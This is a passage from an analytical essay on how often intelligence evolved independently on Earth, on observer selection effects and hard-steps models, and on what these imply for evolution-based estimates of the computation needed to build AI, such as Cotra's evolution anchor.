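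For a fairer count, researchers would fix a set of tasks and a pass mark in advance. They would choose species from across the evolutionary tree, including some that nobody expects to do well, and adapt the tasks to each animal's body and senses without changing the pass mark. Nobody has done this on the scale required, and tests for animals as different as crows and dolphins may never be fully comparable.

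Until then, it makes more sense to give each case a probability than to include or exclude it outright. In the Poisson model, a definite origin halves the chance of failure in a rerun, so a case that someone is *p* sure of multiplies that chance by 1 − *p* ÷ 2. Someone might be 90% sure that crows are a real and independent case, 70% sure about dolphins, 60% sure that parrots are separate from crows, and 50% sure about elephants. With no origins, the chance of failure would be 71%. Multiplying by 0.55, 0.65, 0.7 and 0.75 reduces it to about 13%, roughly three times the figure for four certain origins.

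## Selection effects that convergent evolution does not remove

The estimates of how often clever animals would evolve again all assume a rerun on Earth, starting from a common ancestor of people and crows. Neither the planet nor the ancestor is a random example of its kind, because the planet produced observers and the ancestor's descendants include them. Crows are outside the human line, but if the planet or the ancestor was extraordinarily lucky, crows benefited from the same luck as we did. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this problem would remain even if a crow's intelligence worked exactly as our ancestors' did.

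### Luck in the shared ancestor

Suppose that some kind of nervous system evolves on most planets with animals, but that the easily extended kind Shulman has in mind evolves on only one in a million. On these rare planets several lineages become clever and one of them may produce observers, while no lineage becomes clever on the others. Every observer then lives on a planet with the easily extended kind and sees clever animals on several branches, just as they would if every nervous system could develop in this way. The likelihood ratio is 1 whether observers find two clever lineages or twenty, because all of them inherited the same easily extended nervous system.

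The timing of evolution might not reveal this kind of luck either. A very long wait for a rare change may show up in a planet's history, but Shulman and Bostrom describe a case with no such delay. Some kind of nervous system evolves quickly on nearly every planet, and the animals that have it fill the niches in which a different kind might have emerged. If the first kind can't evolve to support intelligence, the planet never gets a better one. On the planets where it can, intelligence evolves without an unusual delay, so their history doesn't show how many other planets failed.

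The common ancestor might also have been lucky in something less conspicuous than neurons. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that intelligence could depend on some obscure genetic or physiological mechanism that made little difference to the ancestor, much as separately evolved eyes depend on inherited opsins. Protocadherin genes show how this could happen, since they multiplied separately in octopuses and mammals, but both lineages needed an inherited gene to start from. Nothing suggests that such a gene was hard to evolve, but if it had been, the animals alive today would look the same.

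Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, takes this argument much further. He points out that animals with separately evolved eyes shared ancestors for some 3,500 million years and have been separate for only about 500 million, or about 12% of their history. They therefore evolved their eyes "in the same workshop, with the same tools". He says the same about the large brains of dolphins and people, and concludes that they give us no reason to expect intelligence on other planets. He compares brains with the large noses that tapirs, aardvarks and proboscis monkeys evolved, as elephants did, which nobody takes as evidence that life in general tends to evolve trunks.

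But years are a poor measure of how much the animals share, because for most of those 3,500 million years our ancestors were single cells with no nervous system to improve. A long shared history also weakens the evidence only if it included an unlikely step. If most planets with life evolve small worms with nerves, it doesn't matter that octopuses and people both started there. The comparison with noses fits Shulman and Bostrom's narrower conclusion quite well. Several long noses suggest that lengthening a nose is easy for an animal that already has one, and several intelligent lineages suggest that improving a simple nervous system is easy once an animal has one.

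Mussini replies to Lineweaver that the ancestor we share with octopuses probably had no brain. This answers only the part of Lineweaver's objection that concerns brains, because both we and octopuses still inherited cells and genes from that ancestor.

Life that branched off before nervous systems existed gives some evidence about the earlier period, and it gives less support to the idea that intelligence evolves easily. Lineweaver notes that bacteria and similar organisms have evolved separately from our line for about 3 billion years without producing high intelligence. Plants and fungi haven't produced it either, so there is no case outside the animals comparable to the crow's. This is only weak evidence that nervous systems are hard to evolve, since a bacterium or a rooted plant may have little use for one.

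### How far back each comparison reaches

An intelligent lineage is evidence only about evolution since it split from ours, so the comparison with octopuses covers much more of evolutionary history than the one with dolphins. The table uses an assumed age of 4 billion years for life on Earth.

| Animals compared with humans | Time since the split | Share of life's history | Where luck could still be hidden |
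|---|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | About 560 million years or more | 14% | Complex cells, neurons and the genes of a wormlike ancestor |
| Crows and parrots | About 320 million years | 8% | All of the above, the first vertebrate brains and the pallium |
| Dolphins | Under 100 million years | About 2% | All of the above, the neocortex and mammals' care of their young |

New dates for these splits matter less than they seem to, because what the comparison can test depends on what the common ancestor already had. If octopuses and humans separated 650 million years ago instead of 560 million, the two lineages would have evolved separately for 90 million years longer, but their ancestor would still be the same worm with the same nerves and genes.

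Even combined, these animals provide evidence only about evolution after humans' last common ancestor with the most distantly related of them, the octopus. Dolphins and elephants provide no evidence about the period before mammals, and even conclusive evidence of octopus intelligence would not show how easily neurons evolve. Octopuses' abilities are also the least certain, so the evidence is weakest for the earliest period it covers.

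### Luck in the shared planet

Luck in the planet's conditions could have helped lineages evolve intelligence even after they split. Octopuses and people have had separate ancestors for more than half a billion years, but have shared the same Sun, oceans and atmosphere throughout. Shulman and Bostrom mention the layout of the Solar System, Earth's geology and even the laws of physics as conditions that might be unusually good for intelligence.

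To see how this could mislead observers, suppose that 1% of living planets are favourable, and that observers evolve on 10% of favourable planets but only 0.001% of other living planets. Out of a million living planets, 10,000 are favourable, and about 1,000 of those produce observers. Only about 10 of the other 990,000 do. So about 99% of planets with observers are favourable, compared with 1% of all living planets.

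Now suppose that clever animals also evolve outside any line that leads to observers, on 90% of favourable planets and 0.1% of the rest. Suppose too, for simplicity, that among planets of the same kind, these animals are no more likely where observers exist than where they don't. Such convergence then occurs on 1% of living planets but on 89% of planets with observers. Observers who took their own planet as typical would estimate that observers evolve on about 10% of living planets, when the true figure is about 0.1%.

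The result depends on how rare favourable planets are. In the following table, everything else in the example stays the same:

| Favourable planets | Share of observers' planets that are favourable | Living planets with convergence | Observers' planets with convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1% | 89% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 0.1% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |

In the last row, favourable planets are so scarce that nearly all observers come from the other, far more numerous planets. Those observers would rarely see clever animals on other branches of the tree of life. Finding such animals on Earth therefore favours the first row over the last by about 90 to 1, so convergence still rules out some ways planets could differ.

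The limit exists because unfavourable planets can also produce observers. In this example, a favourable planet is 10,000 times as likely to produce observers as any other, so if favourable planets are much rarer than 1 in 10,000, most observers live on unfavourable ones. If observers could evolve only on favourable planets, there would be no limit, because most observers would see convergence however rare those planets were.

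### The extinction 66 million years ago

A planet can also become more favourable to intelligence partway through its history, and the change can affect lineages that separated long before. The best-known candidate on Earth is the mass extinction that an asteroid impact caused 66 million years ago. EQ rose little among vertebrates during the age of dinosaurs and much more steeply afterwards. Perhaps dinosaurs had confined mammals and birds to ways of life in which a large brain was of little use, and this could change only through a disaster that also spared the lineages capable of becoming intelligent.

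If elephants, crows and people all exist because of the asteroid impact that ended the Cretaceous, observers like us were bound to find that impact in their past. Estimates of how easily intelligence evolves, based on counting its independent origins, would then apply only to reruns of evolution in which a similar impact occurs.

There is some evidence for common causes of this kind. Max Planck Society's *Mammals evolved big brains after big disasters* describes research that traced much of the variation in living mammals' relative brain size to changes after two upheavals. Rodents, bats and carnivores changed markedly after the extinction associated with the asteroid. Whales and primates, the mammals most relevant to the argument, changed when the climate cooled 23 to 33 million years ago, as did seals and bears.

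The link with cooling also has problems. One of the two rises in whales' relative brain size came before that period and the other came after it. Mussini adds that the brains of primates and elephants grew in warm regions, and that large-brained species are more common in warm climates today. He accepts that drier or more variable habitats may have helped particular groups, but thinks such changes were neither new nor widespread enough to explain all the cases.

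His main reply to the extinction argument is that brains approached modern relative sizes only tens of millions of years after the impact. He also thinks the drivers of intelligence differed too much among primates, whales, elephants and birds for one outside event to explain it. The only clear common factor was a complex environment, physical or social, and animals had lived in such environments for more than 500 million years. Cephalopods make a single trigger even less plausible.

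The delay Mussini reports is good evidence that the extinction didn't directly cause these brains to grow, but the extinction might still have been necessary. Mammals' bodies grew first and their brains later, which is what we would expect if the extinction opened up ways of life in which intelligence only gradually became an advantage. Several of the shifts in birds' relative brain size also came soon after the impact.

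Cephalopods are a better test because some may have been clever before the impact, in which case it can't explain their intelligence. But Mussini believes that squid became clever within the last 66 million years, so only octopuses might qualify. Hokkaido University (2026) announced a study of fossil jaws, about 72 to 100 million years old, which found that the earliest known octopuses were giant predators at the top of the food web. The jaws are more worn on one side, so the animals probably favoured that side, which the researchers took as a hint of advanced intelligence. This is weak evidence, since many animals with simple brains also favour one side. If better evidence shows that these octopuses were clever, the extinction can't be the cause in every case, though it could still explain intelligence in birds and mammals.

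Even if the extinction was necessary, it may not have required much luck. Large impacts are probably fairly common over billions of years, and other disasters can also remove dominant animals. The disaster would still have to be of the right severity and come at a useful time. This requirement might make intelligence several times, or perhaps a hundred times, rarer than it appears, but it is hard to see how it could give odds like the 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of Hard Intelligence.

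### Which luck matters to engineers

A lucky planet matters as much as a lucky ancestor when predicting how common intelligence is on other planets, but it matters much less when predicting how hard AI is to build. Engineers don't need a climate that stays stable for 500 million years or an asteroid that removes competing species. Shulman and Bostrom consider it relatively unlikely that geology or a lack of meteor impacts corresponds to any serious problem in designing AI. If only one planet in a billion were favourable, biologists would have to revise their estimates of how common intelligence is, but engineers would have little reason to expect AI to be harder to build.

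A hidden difficulty in evolving neurons is more worrying. Shulman and Bostrom note that computer models predict the behaviour of individual neurons impressively well, but may still leave out a subtle detail that matters. If a large brain depends on that detail, and evolution found it only by extraordinary luck, engineers might build something that behaves like a nervous system in small tests but never develops into a general intelligence.

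Engineers have an advantage over evolution because, as Shulman points out, they can study and dissect animal nervous systems that already work. A combination lock may take a million guesses to open, but someone who can see the combination needs only one. Luck in the origin of neurons is therefore a serious obstacle for engineers only if the important feature is also hard to recognise or copy. Engineers could also reach dead ends by committing to a method that works well at first and then stops improving, but Shulman and Bostrom think that people are better than evolution at abandoning such a method and trying another.

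The success of artificial neural networks gives engineers another reason to worry less. Their units are far simpler than living neurons, yet systems built from them can write fluently, program and solve difficult mathematical problems. Those abilities evidently do not require the additional things that living neurons do. Something that crows do better, such as learning to handle new objects from little experience, might still require them.

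### Evidence that could reduce the doubt

Every clever animal inherited neurons from the same source, so better dating and more clever species can't show how easily neurons evolve. A separate origin of neurons would help, and comb jellies are the best candidate. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* argues for two origins because comb jellies have distinctive synapses and signalling molecules and lack several chemical messengers that other animals use. It considers their fused neurons more likely to be a later specialisation than an original feature. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* still treats the relationship between their neurons and ours as unclear. *Revisiting nerve nets* explains that the term "nerve net" covers many kinds of wiring, so similar-looking nets can't settle the question.

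Even a second origin would not show that neurons capable of supporting large brains are common. Comb jellies have not evolved a complex brain in hundreds of millions of years. Their kind of nervous system may be unable to evolve into one, or a drifting predator may have no use for a brain.

Computer models could test more directly whether simple artificial neurons leave out a detail that intelligence depends on. If researchers used such neurons to reproduce a small animal's wiring, and the model learned new tasks as well as the animal did, a missing detail of that kind would be less likely. Success with larger brains would be stronger evidence, because the detail might matter only at that scale. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model's wiring might be wrong.

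The doubt about the planet requires different evidence. Astronomers could measure how common Earth's conditions are, but biologists would still need to know which of them intelligence depends on. Evidence of intelligent animals from well before a proposed trigger for intelligence would rule out that trigger. The best evidence on both doubts would come from complex animals on another planet that arose separately from life on Earth. Even if they were no more intelligent than worms, biologists could learn whether a nervous system had evolved there.

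## The step to human-level intelligence, which happened once

No crow, dolphin or octopus has reached human-level intelligence, so convergent evolution doesn't show whether the step from clever animals to humans was easy or required a very unlikely event.

The lack of a second case might be evidence that the step to human-level intelligence is hard. If it were easy, other lineages should have taken it too, and humans might expect to share the planet with another civilization or to find its remains.

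### Isolated continents

Lineweaver thinks the absence of a second case counts heavily against the idea that human-level intelligence evolves easily. He names the view he opposes after the film *Planet of the Apes*, in which other apes learn to talk, farm and shoot after a nuclear war ends human civilization. Its supporters imagine an "intelligence niche", a way of life that any sufficiently clever species could take up. Lineweaver replies that if this niche existed, animals on separate continents should have moved into it independently, and none did.

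The Conversation's *What biological clocks and geological rocks tell us about life in space* explains that continents make a good test because land vertebrates on each isolated piece of Pangaea evolved separately for many millions of years after the supercontinent began to break up about 180 million years ago. BBVA OpenMind describes large islands as the sites of evolutionary experiments that never happened, or ended early, on the main continents. Yet South America, Australia, Madagascar and New Zealand all spent tens of millions of years apart without producing anything like a human.

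These experiments were small, however, because the four landmasses make up only about 18% of Earth's land. If the expected number of origins of human-level intelligence is proportional to land area, and we should expect one on the whole planet by now, then we should expect 0.18 on these four. The chance that they produce none is then about 84%. If we should expect three on the whole planet, the chance is still 59%. The isolated landmasses are therefore good evidence only against the view that human-level minds evolve almost anywhere that vertebrates live. They did produce clever animals, including capuchins in South America, cockatoos in Australia and keas in New Zealand.

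Lineweaver also objects to the astronomer Carl Sagan's idea that aliens might be the "functional equivalent of humans", able to build radio telescopes. Only one species on Earth fits this description, so Lineweaver thinks it makes no sense to expect distant aliens to fit it when our closest relatives don't. But a trait found in only one lineage can evolve in others later. Insects were the only flying animals for roughly 100 million years before pterosaurs evolved, and it would have been wrong to conclude during that time that only insects could evolve flight.

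### Why the first species might find itself alone

Shulman and Bostrom answer the argument from absence with preemption, in which the first species to reach human-level intelligence prevents others from evolving it later. Humans have driven many other species extinct and taken over the role of dominant tool user. If the first human-level species usually does this, most civilizations will have no neighbours of similar intelligence, even where such intelligence could otherwise easily evolve again.

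In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Daniel Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence could have evolved several times among hominins (species on our line since it split from chimpanzees) or other primates, and that our own species could then have eliminated the others. They add that researchers still disagree about whether modern humans caused the Neanderthals' extinction.

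Preemption may not be needed to explain why no other lineage has human-level intelligence today. Our species is only about 300,000 years old, and a second lineage is unlikely to have reached human level within such a geologically short time unless such origins are very frequent.

Shulman and Bostrom note that preemption might fail if the first intelligent species could not manipulate objects well enough to develop technology. Most of the clever animals can use tools, but cetaceans may be the exception, which makes them a useful test. Dolphins with human-level minds but no hands would probably not have stopped apes from evolving on land, so people could have ended up sharing the planet with them. Nobody has found such minds in the sea, which is some evidence that they don't evolve easily there.

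### The wait before humans

Clever birds and mammals lived for tens of millions of years before humans without reaching human-level intelligence. No species had reached that level yet, so none could have blocked them.

A selection effect partly explains why no species reached human-level intelligence earlier. If parrots had built a worldwide civilization 10 million years ago, humans would probably never have evolved, and parrots would be the ones asking why no earlier species had done so. Shulman and Bostrom compare the problem to estimating the risk of disasters that would have caused human extinction. People will never find such a disaster in their own past, however common such disasters are on other planets.

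Observers are bound to come first, but if the step to human-level intelligence were very easy, the first civilization should have appeared soon after the first clever animals. To estimate roughly how easy the step could be, suppose that corvids have been clever for 15 million years, parrots for 30 million, dolphins for 18 million and elephants for 19 million, which adds up to 82 million years. If each lineage has the same constant chance per year of reaching human level, the probability that all four fail is *e*^(−82 ÷ *w*), where *w* is the average wait in millions of years.

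| Average wait for one clever lineage | Chance that all four would have failed by now |
|---|---|
| 10 million years | 0.03% |
| 30 million years | 6% |
| 100 million years | 44% |
| 1 billion years | 92% |

The absence of earlier civilizations is thus strong evidence against an average wait of 10 million years per lineage, but not against one of 100 million. With the longer wait, four such lineages would together produce a human-level species about once every 25 million years, if the first didn't prevent later ones from evolving. Human-level intelligence would then evolve easily, relative to the billions of years a planet can stay habitable.

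The calculation assumes that all four lineages are equally likely to evolve human-level intelligence, which they probably aren't. If dolphins can't do so without hands and birds can't carry heavier brains in flight, their failure is weaker evidence about what a primate could do.

### From apes to humans in 10 million years

Mussini argues from the speed of human evolution that the last step to human-level intelligence was fairly easy. Highly intelligent, social, tool-using animals took more than 500 million years to evolve, but the change from the earliest hominins to modern humans took only 5 to 10 million. By contrast, the events that researchers usually suspect were hard steps, such as the origin of complex cells, are hundreds of millions to billions of years apart.

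Mussini also finds partial parallels for much of what happened in human evolution. Capuchins in savanna-like places come down to the ground, walk on two legs while carrying stones, and learn from one another how to use them. Monkeys that pound stones make sharp flakes by accident, and these are almost indistinguishable from some of the earliest supposed cutting tools, so toolmaking could have begun with a common behaviour. Relative brain size also grew faster in some relatives of dolphins during the last 10 million years than it did in human evolution.

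Neanderthals are the closest to a second case. Their line had separated from ours by 430,000 years ago, and both lines later had brains of more than 1,400 cubic centimetres. Neanderthals made tools with several parts, used fire and wore ornaments. Mussini leaves open whether they could have built a civilization. If they could, the last few hundred thousand years of human evolution probably needed little luck. But Neanderthals inherited large brains and stone tools from the ancestor they shared with us, so they provide no evidence about how much luck was needed in the several million years before the split.

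Mussini's comparison with earlier transitions is suggestive, but to correct it for selection, we have to ask how long hard steps would appear to take on planets where they all succeeded.

### Picking locks against the clock

Hanson (1998) worked this out in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, and Shulman and Bostrom quote his illustration of the result. In it, people try to open five combination locks, one after another, by random guessing. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. Each person has one hour, and we hear only from those who open all five.

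A successful person might report times of 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks took about as long as usual. The three harder ones took similar times, although the hardest normally takes 100 times as long as the easiest of them. Even a lock with an average time of a million years would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in successful attempts.

This happens because a very hard lock is about equally unlikely to open in any given minute, so even if we know it opened within the hour, we know almost nothing about when. If several hard locks all open within the hour, the times they open are like points scattered at random across it. *n* such points divide the hour into *n* + 1 parts with the same average length, including the time left over at the end.

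We can now calculate how often a hard step would look quick. Let *T* be the whole period in which a planet is habitable. The first wait is longer than *x* only if all *n* points miss the first *x* years, which has a probability of (1 − *x* ÷ *T*)^*n*. The other waits have the same distribution, so for any one of them:

P(wait shorter than *x*) = 1 − (1 − *x* ÷ *T*)^*n*

Shulman and Bostrom use a habitable period of about 5.5 billion years. The habitable time Earth has left gives a rough idea of *n*. If Earth stays habitable for another 1.1 billion years, a fifth of the period, the chance of having at least that much time left is 0.8^*n*. That is 33% for five hard steps and 21% for seven, but only 1% for twenty. The physicist Brandon Carter, who introduced hard steps in 1983, first proposed one or two, because he assumed that Earth would stay habitable as long as the Sun shone steadily. He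 later raised the number, as the title of *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) indicates.

The table gives the chance that one particular hard step would follow the previous one within various lengths of time.

| Length of the wait | One hard step | Five hard steps | Seven hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 million years | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Under 30 million years | 0.5% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
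| Under 100 million years | 1.8% | 8.8% | 12% |
| Under 560 million years | 10% | 41% | 53% |

Apes and Old World monkeys separated roughly thirty million years ago. If a hard step lay between monkey-like intelligence and ours, and it first became possible then, it happened surprisingly soon. With five hard steps in all, the probability of a wait that short is only 2.7%. Mussini's argument, at least in this form, therefore still holds after correcting for selection.

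### What a short wait leaves open

The 2.7% figure depends on when the wait began. Suppose human-level thought needed a lucky change in how brains store the order of events, and this change could have happened in any animal with a brain. The wait would then have lasted more than 500 million years, which is not surprising for a hard step. Once the change happened in an already clever ape, observers could have followed quickly because no other hard step remained.

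For this reason, Shulman and Bostrom allow for one hard step in the 6 million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees, but not two. A single lucky change could have come after a very long wait. If there were two, the second must have come within 6 million years of the first, which has a probability of about 0.5% if there were five hard steps in total. The timing is therefore much stronger evidence against a series of lucky changes in human evolution than against a single one.

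Luck could also have been needed for a prerequisite that was in place shortly before the rapid change began. Perhaps a species needs grasping hands, a long childhood, life in groups and a habitat where tools are especially useful. If few planets ever produce that combination, the rapid change on Earth doesn't show how long human-level intelligence would take to evolve elsewhere.

The earlier worked example shows how much the timing might change someone's mind. After learning about crows, the person had 50% credence in easy evolution, 25% in an early hard step and 25% in a late one. Suppose half of the credence in a late hard step is on a change that needed monkey-like intelligence first, which gives the short wait a probability of 2.7%, and the short wait has a 50% chance under every other option. Credence in a hard step of either kind then falls from 50% to 43%, and credence in a late one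 falls from 25% to 15%. Most of that 15% is on a change that could have come much earlier.

Hanson's model also assumes that a step's chance of happening stays constant once its prerequisites are in place. If that chance rose over time, as Mussini believes, a late arrival is less surprising and the probabilities in the table are only a rough guide.

### Would human-like minds evolve again?

Biologists and philosophers looking at the same record disagree about whether human-level intelligence would evolve again. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought it very unlikely. In a 1995 debate with Sagan, which Lineweaver quotes, Mayr counted more than 28 phyla (the main divisions of the animal kingdom) and found intelligence in only one, or two if cephalopods qualify. Among the thousands of subdivisions of the group that includes vertebrates, he found high intelligence in only one small part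 of the primates.

Mayr used the same method for eyes, which may have evolved about 40 times, and concluded that they were not improbable. But a count of one is harder to interpret than a count of 40, because the first species to take even an easy step can prevent others from taking it. Mayr's count shows that high intelligence is rare per lineage, while Sagan was asking how likely it is to evolve anywhere on a planet. He argued that there could be many routes to a species that builds radio telescopes, and that their total probability could be substantial even if each was unlikely.

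At the other extreme, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues in *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003) that evolution repeatedly arrives at the same workable designs, such as the sabre teeth of both marsupial and placental hunters. He concludes that something like a human should eventually appear wherever complex life develops far enough, although he thinks suitable planets may be very rare. His examples support this conclusion only by analogy, because none of them is a second human-level mind.

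The philosopher Russell Powell took a middle position in 2020. He accepted that complex brains and intelligence in a broad sense can evolve repeatedly, but thought that the cumulative learning behind human culture depended on an unlikely combination of circumstances. Mussini quotes him as applying this to planets where life has evolved "complex brains, sociality, and intelligence broadly conceived". Powell is right to treat cumulative culture separately, since we have repeated cases only of complex brains and broad intelligence. But a single case of cumulative culture is also weak evidence that it was improbable, and Mussini's argument from speed counts against some of the possible reasons for thinking it was.

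### A slow planet instead of unlikely steps

Mills and colleagues question whether the history of life contains any hard steps. Carter had inferred such steps from the coincidence that intelligence took a large part of Earth's habitable lifetime to evolve, since he saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match the life of the Sun. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we should have appeared when Earth was younger. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence typically takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that it evolved in time on Earth by luck.

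Mills and colleagues instead attribute the delay to Earth's surface, which they say was unsuitable for people for most of its history. Judging from the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, and open-air fires need about 88%. Oxygen settled near its modern level only 400 to 420 million years ago, about 91% of the way through Earth's history. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen, though much less. In The Space Review, the researchers argue that human-like intelligence may be a more predictable result of life and the planet changing together than most people think.

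They present this as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. The alternative depends on the rise of oxygen itself being likely. If that rise was very unlikely, the hard steps would be geological instead of biological, and planets with intelligence would still be rare. If telescopes find that many rocky planets with signs of life also have oxygen-rich atmospheres, the early steps that produced Earth's oxygen were probably not hard.

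Oxygen explains much less about the step to human-level intelligence. The air had been suitable for people for nearly 400 million years before hominins appeared, and every clever bird and mammal breathed it. For this step, Mills and colleagues rely on the continuity between human and animal abilities and on the possibility that our own species removed its rivals.

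## What convergence implies for evolution-based compute estimates

If engineers can't design an intelligent machine, they could in principle let a computer evolve one. They would simulate animals with nervous systems, let the cleverest reproduce, and continue until one reached human-level intelligence. Several people have estimated how much computation this would take, and the answer depends partly on how often evolution succeeds. In this section, FLOP means the total number of arithmetic operations, FLOPS means operations per second, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

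### Counting the world's neurons

Shulman and Bostrom begin their estimate with the first nervous systems, because engineers who have electricity don't need to reinvent the chemistry of living cells. They count neurons instead of animals because testing each candidate usually takes most of the compute in artificial evolution, and here a test means simulating the candidate's brain as it develops and learns.

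The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. This estimate is deliberately high, since most small insects probably have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom then multiply by ten to allow for crustaceans, birds, mammals and other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10 million of them, with under 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

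To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run a billion times faster than life. The speed it needs is therefore 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × the cost of simulating one neuron, which depends on how much detail matters:

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year run (FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as one unit | 1–10 | 10³⁴–10³⁵ |
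| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Each neuron divided into many compartments | 10⁹–10¹⁰ | 10⁴³–10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end should apparently be 10³⁴, a thousand times higher.

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ FLOPS was more likely than not enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. Divided among the brain's 86 billion neurons, these figures come to about 12,000 and 12 billion FLOPS per neuron. An estimate of 1,000 is therefore somewhat low for a human neuron, though perhaps not for an insect's, and the most detailed models in the table are probably unnecessary.

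When Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century of such progress would still have fallen just short of 10³¹ FLOPS. They concluded that rerunning evolution would be feasible only if engineers could make it far more efficient, which might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

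### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a report on when transformative AI might arrive. By this she meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation needed to train such a system, using the methods of 2020, with six quantities taken from biology. The largest, known as the evolution anchor, is the computation performed by animal nervous systems over evolutionary history. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her calculation:

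10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOPS per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra's evolutionary anchor treats a nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical animal. Her reasoning, quoted in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022), is that today's 7 billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOPS each, perform nearly as much computation as all the nematodes, but there were no people for most of evolutionary history, while the number of very small animals probably stayed about the same.

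At 1,000 FLOPS per neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give a total of 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's figure. A nematode has roughly 300 neurons, so Cotra in effect assumed about 30 times fewer neurons and 30 times less computation per neuron. The remaining factor of three comes from rounding, since a billion years is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds. Neither set of assumptions is clearly better, so the gap gives some idea of how rough these estimates are.

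Cotra put 10% of her credence on the evolution anchor, 80% on the five anchors that imply less computation, and 10% on the possibility that training would take more computation than any of the six anchors implied. The evolution anchor therefore served mainly as a soft upper limit. However, her formula ignores the selection effect because it doesn't account for the luck evolution may have needed. It assumes that success takes only as much computation as evolution used on one planet where it succeeded.

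### The price of failed planets

Suppose that a fraction *p* of Earth-like histories produce human-level intelligence. Someone who reran evolution would then need 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost is:

expected cost = computation in one history ÷ *p*

If one evolutionary history in a thousand produces intelligence, Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP rises to 10⁴⁴. Under Hard Intelligence, where the fraction is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, it rises to 10¹⁰⁴¹, which is too large to be a useful upper limit.

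Convergence helps with only part of *p*, which is the product of the chances of getting through each stretch of evolution:

| Stretch | Evidence on the chance of success | Effect on expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| First neurons to early land vertebrates | Octopuses, so far as they count as clever | Unknown, but probably modest if they do |
| Early land vertebrates to crow-level cognition | One to four origins outside the human line | Multiplied by about 1.04 to 1.5 |
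| Crow-level cognition to human level | A single case and its timing | Unknown |

The middle row uses the earlier estimate that a rerun of evolution on Earth would fail to produce clever animals between 4% and 35% of the time. Even the 35% figure adds less than a fifth of an order of magnitude to the compute estimate. The adjustment in the last row could be far larger, and finding more examples of clever birds would not reduce it.

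Counting several origins of intelligence also lowers the estimated computation per origin, since one Earth's worth of computation produced all of them. The reduction is small: dividing 10⁴¹ by four gives 2.5 × 10⁴⁰, which is 0.6 orders of magnitude lower, and dividing by eight lowers it by 0.9. Both reductions are much smaller than the uncertainty about how much computation it takes to simulate one neuron, and they apply to the estimate for crow-level intelligence, not human-level intelligence.

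An average compute estimate can also mislead forecasters. Someone who is 90% sure that every rerun of evolution would succeed, and otherwise thinks that one in a million would, should expect to need about 100,000 reruns on average, even though they think one would probably be enough. Reporting the two cases separately, with 90% credence on 10⁴¹ FLOP and 10% on 10⁴⁷, is more useful than reporting an average of 10⁴⁶.

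### One long run instead of many short ones

The 1/*p* correction assumes that the engineers restart evolution after each failure. Evolution on a real planet stops when the planet becomes uninhabitable, but a simulation could continue for as long as someone paid for it.

Running evolution for longer makes a large difference if the difficulty lies in a series of hard steps. While success is still unlikely, the chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ, so with six steps, ten times as much time makes success about a million times as likely. Turning a small chance *p* into a good one requires a run longer by a factor of roughly (1/*p*)^(1/*n*). If one planet in 10²⁰ succeeds, that factor is about 2,000 with six hard steps and about 5 million with three.

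Ege Erdil used similar reasoning to estimate how much to correct Cotra's anchor. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he started from a later model of Hanson's, in which about one planet in 10²⁰ produces a civilization that expands through space, after around six hard steps. He combined this with John Schulman's observation that one long computation is much more useful than many short ones, and concluded that luck would add at most about six orders of magnitude. That would put the anchor between 10⁴¹ and 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

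Erdil also argued that no correction may be needed. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all arose in the last 10 million years, and hard steps are typically about 300 million years apart, then those abilities probably weren't hard steps. This resembles Mussini's argument from the speed of human evolution and has the same gaps.

Running evolution for longer may not help if it has reached a dead end. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the first nervous system fills every niche but can never support intelligence, so another billion years would only produce more animals with the same limitation. The engineers would have to start again, and the full 1/*p* would apply.

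### A budget for birds alone

Most of the neurons in these totals belonged to insects or worms that had nothing to do with the evolution of crows. A narrower estimate would count only the neurons of the group in which intelligence arose. The calculation below illustrates this approach and is not a published estimate.

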